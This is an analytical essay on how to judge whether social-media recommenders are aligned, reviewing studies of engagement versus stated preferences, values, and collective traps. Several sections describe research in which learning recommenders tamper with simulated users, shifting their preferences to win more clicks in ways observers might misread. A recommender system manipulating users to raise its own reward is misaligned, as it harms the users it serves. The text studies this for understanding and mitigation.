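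A firm's decision to change its ranking does not prove that the old ranking was misaligned. Facebook reduced the weight of comments and shares on political posts only after critics had attacked it over how election protesters used the platform before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, said that the downsides of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits. Perhaps they always had, in which case the old ranking had been failing Facebook for years. Or perhaps the criticism had made divisive posts more damaging to the firm, and the old ranking had suited it well enough until then. The switch to default break reminders could be explained in either way too.

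By this standard, harm to users counts as misalignment only if the firm cares about it or eventually loses money because of it. A feed that people regret watching is misaligned with Meta if its executives would give up some engagement to prevent the regret, or if enough of those people leave, sue or put off advertisers. Otherwise, the feed is aligned with Meta even though people regret watching it.

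## Judging the recommender by what users want

Someone who regrets an evening on Instagram probably doesn't care whether the feed served Meta's interests. If users are the principals, a recommender is aligned when it gives them what they want. But our Instagram user asked for friends' posts and then watched strangers' videos, so it isn't obvious which she wanted.

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Recommenders usually do well when judged by revealed preferences. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. If people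 use most what they like best, the algorithmic feed served them better. The judge in Meta's antitrust case reasoned similarly about Reels.

Stated preferences can reverse this verdict even though the system boundary and the principal stay the same.

### Why people watch more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, so the host assumes he loves them and refills it. But the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, the host could safely have refilled it.

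The model divides a user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a reflective part, system 2. If a video appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it does not, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep her there.

Let v be the average value of a video to system 2, and W the value of whatever else the user could do with the time. After each video, system 2 is still interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it. The probability that she goes on to the next video on impulse is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

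A session then has two phases. In the first, she watches videos she wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but impulse keeps her watching. This lasts for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. Therefore:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means how well the session serves system 2's preferences. The user does not open the app if her utility would be negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five videos on average.

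| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 5/6, she watches twice as much and her utility falls from 5 to 0. A firm that tracked only viewing would see it climb steadily until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the firm can change only moreishness, the feed that maximises viewing always leaves the user with zero utility.

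Better videos would also increase viewing. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, she watches eight videos, the same number as when p is 0.75, but her utility is 8 instead of 2. The firm cannot tell the two feeds apart by session length.

Some moreishness can be good for her if more gripping videos are also better. Suppose the value of a video is 2 + p. Engagement and utility then rise together until p is roughly 0.55, when she watches about six videos and her utility peaks at about 6.5. Beyond that, her utility falls while engagement keeps rising, to a peak of more than 14 videos when p is about 0.9 and her utility is back to zero.

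Engagement and utility can also diverge when the user isn't impulsive. Someone who wants to fix a tap might need ten rambling videos when five good ones would do. Suppose each rambling video is worth 1.3 to her and each good one is worth 2. After subtracting 1 per video for her time, her utility is 3 from the longer series and 5 from the shorter one.

The firm in this model wants to make its users as happy as possible and fails only because it infers what they want from their behaviour. A public broadcaster with no advertising could make the same mistake. Maximising engagement still works well if nothing in the feed is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

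Kleinberg and colleagues do not measure which real feeds are more like chips and which are more like salad. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, while acknowledging that one could say she has two inconsistent sets. This is a choice of standard, and by system 1's preferences the ten-video feed is the best in the table.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Experiments can test whether users' stated wants differ from their behaviour. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest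 tweets from accounts the person followed. This reverse-chronological feed is a useful baseline because it depends on whom people follow, which is a fairly deliberate choice.

Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards their political opponents or another out-group, and how it made them feel about each side.

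The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much answers varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors of political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
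| Out-group animosity in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers want tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The extra anger does not by itself show that the recommender failed users, because some people may want angry tweets. Only the last two rows use the users' stated preferences as the standard. By that standard, the recommender did barely better than a chronological feed for tweets overall and failed for political ones, even though Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

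The engagement feed made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and reduce the other three emotions, since Twitter needs people to come back. They also asked GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets' content, in case readers had misjudged the tweets' authors, and its answers showed a similar pattern.

They then built a third feed, the stated-preference feed, from each person's answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so available, with ties broken at random. Compared with the engagement feed, its tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan, and readers felt happier.

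This feed also contained less out-group animosity, but almost all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Partisanship fell mainly because the feed removed tweets by political opponents, which made it more agreeable to the reader. This is a success by the users' own standard, since they got more of what they asked for, though someone who objects that people should hear from their opponents is judging the feed by a different standard.

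The side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties by out-group animosity instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The original result may also be partly due to the small pool of tweets. Half of them came from the engagement feed, which may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall: 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of users in a 2020 survey. The results also describe Twitter as it was in early 2023. The ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement at the time and now predicts fifteen, and X says it has since changed how it treats replies. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can diverge on a large platform, but it doesn't measure how far they diverge on X today.

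### What people value and what they want to see

A person's general values offer a third standard. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and achievement, that people in different cultures rank differently. These values were the main subject of *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users whose replies seemed to shape their feeds. The researchers compared participants' own values with those expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, then estimated which values made such a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

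The table shows how closely each set of posts matched participants' values in autumn 2024. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order of priorities, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Amplified by X's ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| They liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| They reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
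| They replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's ranking favoured the posts that matched those values less well. The correlation for amplified posts was weak but clearly negative, at −0.15 overall. The ranking promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was 0.04 for Republicans and −0.20 for Democrats. By this standard, the same recommender may be aligned with one group of users and misaligned with another.

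Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, so engagement as a whole is not obviously the problem. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop, especially for Democrats, in which people who reply angrily to posts are then shown more posts of the same kind. Twitter's published code weighted replies up to 27 times as heavily as likes. But the engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the figures for replies rest on about 65.

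Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the research, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of some Democrats' replies, but people are more likely to like and repost content they agree with.

People's values can also differ from their wants. Someone who cares most about her family may open X to read about football, and a feed full of football would match her wants better than her values. This may be why Epstein and colleagues' overall result is negative while the Twitter audit's is slightly positive. Participants in the audit answered questions about particular tweets, whereas a values questionnaire covers life in general.

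The experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues, came closer to joining the two. In the first, 141 X users completed a 57-question survey of their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own "For You" posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

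In the second experiment, 250 users used sliders to choose for themselves which values to promote or demote. They recognised the resulting feed in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for those who moved one slider and 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their survey answers, so what they wanted in a feed was related to what they valued in life, but far from identical to it.

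These experiments show that people can describe a feed they want and recognise it when they see it. They did not measure whether people preferred that feed to X's, or whether they would still choose it after a month. Both feeds drew on posts that X had selected, so nobody saw what a value-based system would have found on the rest of the platform.

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that lets users re-rank their X feeds by any combination of 78 values, drawn from research on subjects ranging from well-being to productive discourse. Such tools could reproduce the side effect that the Twitter audit found. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds ranked by values might become "value echo chambers", although he speculated that many people also care about seeing diverse posts.

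### If it is so bad, why do people come back?

One reply is that people keep returning to their feeds, even though nobody makes them open Instagram and those who dislike it can delete it. Returning is better evidence of what users want than time spent, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate act than watching the next video. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides to return.

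But returning shows only that she expects the app to be at least as good as whatever else she could do. With p at 0.75 in the earlier example, she comes back for a utility of 2, although the same videos without the moreishness would give her 5. Her return is evidence that Instagram is better for her than no Instagram, but to judge the recommender we need to know whether another ranking would serve her better. She may also misjudge how long she will stay, or follow a friend's link without having decided to visit.

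Visits are more informative when considered alongside session length. If a change lengthens sessions but drives some people away, the new feed is probably harder to stop using and less useful. Instagram users who had Reels came back more often and spent about a third longer per visit, which suggests that Reels made Instagram more valuable to many of them. However, the figures don't establish how much of that extra viewing people wanted. The model also leaves out habit, which could bring people back more often without making them better off.

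*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But those based on ideal preferences left people feeling that their time was better spent and that they were better off. They also made people more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. This weakens the assumption that the most tempting feed is also the one that keeps users, though people who are inclined to return may not do so.

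It also shows how much a survey's result depends on its question, since one recommender scores better when users are asked "Did you enjoy that?" and the other when they are asked "Are you better off?" Even the question in the Twitter audit is ambiguous, because someone who wants more tweets "like" a given one may be thinking of its author, subject or tone.

Surveys have other weaknesses. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Participants in their own study assessed about 20 tweets each and may have grown tired. People can also be wrong about their feeds. Participants in Epstein and colleagues' study thought X's ranking was mildly in line with their values, when on average it ran against them.

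Users say they want more posts from friends, but seeing more or fewer of them barely changed how much time people spent on Facebook. Perhaps users care less about friends' posts than they claim, or perhaps seeing more of them would make the same amount of time more enjoyable. We can't tell which from time spent, but asking people after each session how satisfied they were might help.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement can be trusted. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so a firm cannot easily rank every post by them. But it can check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and rely less on engagement if they do not. It can also ask people how long they want to spend on the app and compare their answers with how long they stay. The firm should not aim to eliminate unwanted viewing, however, since it would meet that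 goal if users never opened the app. In the example where gripping videos are also better, the best feed for the user still includes about one video more than she wanted.

Break reminders are another way to test what users want. In the model, a user who still wants to watch will dismiss the reminder, while a user watching only on impulse will probably leave. Meta expected its core metrics to fall if "Take a Break" became the default. If Meta was right, some teenagers were ready to stop once interrupted. That would be behavioural evidence against the feed, although a reminder might also drive away people who were enjoying themselves but found it annoying.

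Many platforms already use surveys in their ranking. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that firms often predict how a user would answer a survey question about a post and use the prediction to help rank it. They also agreed that this can improve retention, so giving users more of what they ask for need not cost the operator money. Most feeds still rank posts mainly by engagement.

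Even perfect measurement of what a user wants would not resolve conflicts between her own judgements. If she enjoys an hour of videos at the time and regrets it the next morning, both reports can be accurate, and someone still has to decide which one should guide the recommender. What the feed has been showing her may also have influenced her later judgement.

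## Recommenders that change the users they are judged by

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that training a recommender to win clicks can lead it to change what its users want. His argument has four steps.

1. The recommender earns a reward whenever a user clicks on something it shows.
2. It wins clicks more reliably from users whose choices are easy to predict.
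3. What it shows people can change their preferences, and some changes make people more predictable. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.
4. A capable enough optimiser may therefore win more clicks by changing its users than by serving them as they are.

The second step needs a qualification. Users have to become people who predictably click, because someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but gives the recommender no clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, makes the broader point that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones.

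Russell goes further and claims that social media algorithms have already done this, and that the resurgence of fascism is one of the consequences. The four steps describe only what a capable optimiser could do, so they don't establish that Facebook's or YouTube's algorithms did it.

### The same user, before and after

If Russell is right, a recommender can be judged misaligned by the preferences a user had when she joined but aligned by the ones she has now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Seeing one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further one is worth 100. Suppose a recommender shows him ten in a row, and showing him none would be worth 0.

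| Whose preferences are the standard | Value of the ten recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's before the first one | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 |
| Bob's after the last one | 1,000 |

Every row has the same system boundary and the same principal, Bob. The verdict changes only with the date of the preferences used to judge the recommender, and the recommender does best when judged by the preferences it produced itself.

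Ashton and Franklin (2022) warn in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that a machine-learning system often influences the preferences it learns. So if Bob clicks more each month, the operator can't tell from his clicks alone whether the recommender has discovered his tastes or changed them.

### What the recommender has to be like

Whether a recommender would do this depends largely on how its training assigns credit. A next-click learner judges each recommendation only by the response to that recommendation. The ranking X has published is close to this, since it scores a post by the actions that the post itself is likely to attract. Reinforcement learning can also credit a recommendation with what happens later. The system learns to maximise

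r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, the system is a next-click learner and leaves Bob alone, because the first conspiracy theory costs it 100. Over an unlimited series of recommendations, converting him pays as soon as γ exceeds 0.5.

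In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a reinforcement learning recommender on five simulated readers. It made 30 recommendations to a reader, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side raises readers' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

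A next-click learner given these odds would show this reader only left-wing articles, for an expected 12 clicks. But suppose ten right-wing articles are enough to bring her to the 75% ceiling. If the recommender showed those first, she would click about one of them and 15 of the 20 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of about 16.

The trained system found such a plan. With the left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series testing their tastes, then mostly showed them right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on, and benefited afterwards. An observer might have mistaken the right-wing articles for an attempt at political balance. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore count recommendations as tampering if the same training would have produced different ones in a world where recommendations could not change the reader. By this definition, the system tampered with every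 reader except the centrist.

The result depends on the polarising effect that the researchers built into their simulated readers, based loosely on studies of real social media users. They also chose a learning method guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. The experiment therefore shows that a long-term learner can find and use such an effect where one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people. Operators are interested in long-term learners. By 2022, YouTube, Meta and others had published work on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues.

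Restricting a recommender to the next click would protect Bob from conspiracy theories but expose him to misleading headlines. Such clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

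A next-click learner may also come to change users if an outside process selects for that. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained groups of short-sighted learners side by side. At regular intervals, an outer program replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and made small random changes to every learner's settings. No individual learner considered its later effects, but the outer program favored any that happened to have made their environment easier. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer program changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it.

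Operators do something similar when they run A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a feed and the firm keeps the version that performs best. The length of the test affects how much later clicks count, as the discount factor does. Suppose version A gets 100 clicks per user every week, while version B gets 98 in the first week but gradually changes its users' tastes and gets 106 by the fourth. The firm would keep A after a one-week test, but it would keep B if it compared clicks in the fourth week, even though neither version plans ahead and nobody at the firm intended to change users.

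Krueger and colleagues' experiments don't test this analogy directly. Their outer program copied the learners' internal parameters many times, whereas a firm chooses between a few versions and may also look at surveys or complaints. As a remedy, they kept moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated news service.

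### Estimating the change before launch

Ideally, an operator would find out what a new recommender will do to its users before launching it. Carroll and colleagues built a simulation to see whether this is possible. Each simulated user's preference was an angle on a circle, starting near 130°. Users mostly chose items that suited their current preference, but over time they drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, an assumption borrowed from economics. Carroll and colleagues built Russell's third step into the simulation by making users' choices less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

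Operators of real recommenders can see what people choose but not what they prefer. The researchers trained a neural network on the histories of thousands of simulated users, each ten choices long. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her past choices, then predicts her next choice using an assumed rule about how people choose. To test a new recommender, the researchers use the network to simulate a user. The recommender offers some items, the network generates a choice, and that choice is added to the history. Repeating these steps forecasts how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

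We can't tell from a forecast alone whether a change in users' preferences is unwelcome, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues wanted to compare it with how a user's preferences would change if she could see and digest everything available. Nobody has such data, so they used a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes "natural". They then trained some recommenders with a penalty for shifts away from safe preferences. In practice, this meant adding together how engaging a user's chosen items were according to her current, initial and natural preferences.

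| Preferences used as the standard | Next-click recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those the recommender produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users began with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender ranks best of the three when judged by the preferences it produced, and worst by the other two standards. The next-click recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

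The penalised recommender loses about 30% on engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss, though few operators would. Their forecasts also overrated the recommender without the penalty. The table uses the simulated users' true preferences, but when the network had to estimate them, that recommender scored 1.28 by users' initial preferences and 2.05 by their natural ones. An operator relying on these estimates would have mistaken two failures for modest successes, but would still have ranked the penalised version higher.

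Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a long-term learner would shift users' preferences, and they warn that not every real platform will work this way. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much such undesirable influence happens in practice.

### Evidence from real users

The best evidence since then comes from the seven-week experiment on X, in which Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 4,965 people about politics after assigning them to a feed. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the algorithmic feed said that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The people who were moved also became more negative about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise. On an index of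 all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but clearly distinguishable from zero.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people who tried the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them. Even their chronological feeds ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the survey missed.

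These results support Russell's claim that a feed can change people's opinions, but they give less support to his explanation of why. If X's recommender were making users more predictable by making them more extreme, we might expect stronger partisanship or more affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. Neither changed detectably, although seven weeks is a short time for such stable attitudes to change. The experiment also didn't test whether the ranking promoted conservative posts because of their later effect on readers. Those posts may simply have attracted more engagement from readers with the opinions they already held.

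Users' behaviour can change lastingly without any change in their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended because the recommender had learned from what people did during it and gave them a different feed afterwards. Much of what changed was the recommender's information about users, though someone looking only at their clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed their tastes.

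Sometimes changing the user is the purpose of the service. A tool for exploring music, for example, is meant to change what people listen to. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week experiment in which Liang and Willemsen gave Spotify users different starting playlists in such a tool. The users' profiles still showed some effect at the end, which the survey counts as a potential benefit.

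Sceptics can accept all of these findings and still doubt that today's recommenders change people in order to predict them. Making a user more predictable is slow and uncertain, while showing her something she already likes gets a click immediately. The algorithm would have to detect a small, delayed benefit in very noisy data. A recommender may also increase her viewing by introducing her to a channel she had never heard of, which gives her new information without necessarily changing what she wants. The evidence for the wider worries is not much stronger. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes mixed, and complain that nearly every paper seems to define these terms differently.

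One reply is that difficulty protects users only while optimisers are weak. Russell's conclusion is about capable optimisers, and a learner with more data and a longer horizon will find fainter effects. Another reply is that selection between versions of a feed could favour those that change users, even if none of them represents that as a goal. Both replies are reasonable and justify checking, but they aren't evidence that it has happened. A recommender's aim, however, matters less to the verdict on it than this dispute suggests. If X's feed changed what a user thinks about Ukraine, judging the feed by her old opinions may give a different answer from judging it by her new ones, whether the change was a strategy or a side effect.

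### Users who steer the recommender

So far the user has been passive, but people also try to train their feeds, for instance by scrolling quickly past a video to avoid seeing more like it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks when this is worth the effort. The model is a Stackelberg game in which the users, as leaders, commit to a strategy and the algorithm, as follower, chooses the response that maximizes engagement. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's reflective part decides whether to engage and her impulsive part decides for how long.

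Shirali's example is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening for longer. Let the calm music be worth b to her and the singer a, with b larger than a. If she accepts the singer whenever the service suggests him, she gets a every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing on that occasion, but the service infers what she wants and plays calm music from then on. With a discount factor γ for her own future rewards, refusing is better when

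γb / (1 − γ) > a / (1 − γ), or γ > a / b.

Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she plans. She should refuse only if

horizon > b / (b − a).

If she values calm music at 10 and the singer at 8, the critical horizon is 5 recommendations. It falls to 2 if she values the singer at 5 and rises to 10 if she values him at 9. Users who plan further ahead than the critical horizon steer the algorithm towards their interests. The others accept whatever keeps them listening longest, so the algorithm in effect steers them towards its objective.

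The condition applies when most of the evidence from other users favours the singer. If enough of them share the listener's wish for calm music and are willing to reject the singer's music, the service recommends calm music from the start and the listener has nothing to give up.

A small costly signal, such as a button for showing disinterest, makes steering easier. The user no longer has to refuse the singer completely, because pressing the button tells the service what she wants while she still listens some of the time. If s is the length of a calm session divided by the length of a session with the singer, and c is the cost of pressing the button, the condition becomes

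horizon > (b − as + c) / (b − a).

If b is 10, a is 8, sessions with the singer are twice as long and the cost is 1, the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. X's "not interested" option could work like this if the ranking gives it enough weight.

The model optimistically assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly infers their strategies. It also keeps a user's interests fixed throughout a session, so being short-sighted changes the music a listener ends up with but not their tastes. A user changed by a feed in the way Russell fears would no longer see any reason to press the button.

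### Which self should be the standard?

Suppose that after two years of Reels, our Instagram user stops asking for friends' posts and says she prefers strangers' videos. The feed has failed her if we judge it by her earlier preferences, but it serves her well if we judge it by her present ones.

If a recommender is judged by the user's earlier preferences, it seems to gain nothing by giving her new ones. But this standard counts every acquired taste as a failure, including a love of pottery she discovered through a stranger's video, and it can even reward changing her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, where he becomes someone who hates being a poet, and then keep him there.

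People often understand what they want better after trying it, which is a reason to judge a recommender by its users' later preferences. But when the recommender can influence its users, this is the most permissive standard, because it allows any change, no matter how the recommender caused it, as long as the user ends up content.

An attractive compromise is to judge the feed by the preferences our user would have developed without it. This standard allows her to lose interest in her friends' posts if she would have done so anyway. Meta could estimate those preferences, because it kept Reels from a control group. If that group still asked for friends' posts after two years and the users with Reels did not, Reels had probably changed what people want. The comparison would be imperfect, since people in the control group still used the rest of Instagram. Turning the algorithm off for existing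 users would work less well, because they would still follow the accounts it had led them to, as users did on X. The feed also gets no credit under this standard for improving on what would have happened without it, which is a serious defect if the system is meant to teach or to help someone give up a bad habit.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight standards, including these three, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious requires every self a person might become to consider the system at least as good as having no system. For Bob, only a policy of doing nothing passes. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. If Bob had disliked opera until he heard one, most people would side with the later Bob. Choosing between the earlier and later Bob therefore depends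 on information that isn't in the table of values, such as how the change came about.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, offers one way to fill the gap. On Brown's account, people are authentic when they act on desires they endorse on reflection and understand themselves well enough to know which desires those are. Other people's suggestions often help with this. A lawyer who went into law to please her parents may not realise she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Brown thinks recommenders can help in the same way, but that opaque ones may mislead users about themselves. Brown therefore wants users to be able to control recommenders and see why they recommend what they do.

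For Instagram, this suggests telling our user how the feed chose her videos, letting her change the feed, and asking whether she still prefers those videos. If she does, there is more reason to judge the feed by her new taste than if she had never known how it worked. But she answers after the feed has changed her, so a feed that had also made her less concerned about manipulation could pass the test.

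## Judging the recommender by its effects on everyone

A recommender can give every user what she wants and still leave all of them worse off than they could be, because the value of a feed to one person depends partly on what everyone else is watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender can show each student on a campus either videos that suit her own taste, which are worth 5 to her, or the trending videos that students talk about, which are worth 4. If everyone else watches the trending videos, missing them lowers the value of the videos to her taste from 5 to 2. A recommender that serves each student as well as it can, given what the others are watching, will then show her the trending videos and do the same for everyone else. Each student gets 4, although each would get 5 if the recommender showed all of them videos to their own taste.

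The recommender has correctly predicted what each student wants. Each would choose the trends if asked, and might not regret it the next morning. The loss appears only when someone compares the feeds they all have with the feeds they could all have had.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for a loss of this kind among American college students. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, then 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users.

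They first asked each user how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. If the researchers selected her, a computer would make a random offer. If the offer was above her price, she would receive it and leave the app. If it was below, she would keep her account. Her best strategy was to name her true price, because a higher one could lose her a deal she wanted and a lower one could commit her to a deal she didn't.

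They then asked how much money she would need to leave the app if they had also offered the other participating students at her university money to leave. Finally, they asked her to decide whether all the participating students, including herself, would leave the app for four weeks, and how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for that. The researchers promised to compensate the others.

| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
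| --- | --- | --- |
| Users would need, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need, if others had offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Non-users would pay, for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

The first and third rows have opposite signs because they compare using the app with different things:

value of using the app = well-being as a user − well-being as the one person left out

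value of the app's existence = well-being as a user − well-being if nobody used it

For TikTok the first value is $55 and the second is −$24. The difference, $79, is how much worse it is for the average user to be left out than to have no TikTok on campus. If we set the user's well-being without TikTok on campus at zero, the answers imply roughly the following values.

| | Others use TikTok | Others stay off |
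| --- | --- | --- |
| **She uses it** | −$24 | $39 |
| **She stays off** | −$79 | $0 |

Each student is better off using TikTok, whatever the others do. But if everyone uses it, they all end up at −$24 instead of zero, which game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agreement to quit together would be hard to keep, because each student would want to go back as soon as the others had left.

Even when the users are the principals throughout, the verdict depends on whether their interests are measured individually or collectively. TikTok's operator would conclude that the app served its users well if it asked what the app was worth to each of them, but not if it asked what the app was worth to them together. A user's return to an app shows that she prefers having it to being the only one without it, but not that she prefers it to a campus where nobody has it. The comparison of Instagram users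 with and without Reels has the same weakness, because those without Reels may have been more likely to leave partly because their friends had it.

The students judged whole apps, so the study does not isolate the effect of the ranking. It does show why an operator can't judge a ranking by individual satisfaction. A recommender that made trends harder to ignore could raise both the amount each student would have to be paid to leave the app alone and the amount students would pay to have it removed for all of them.

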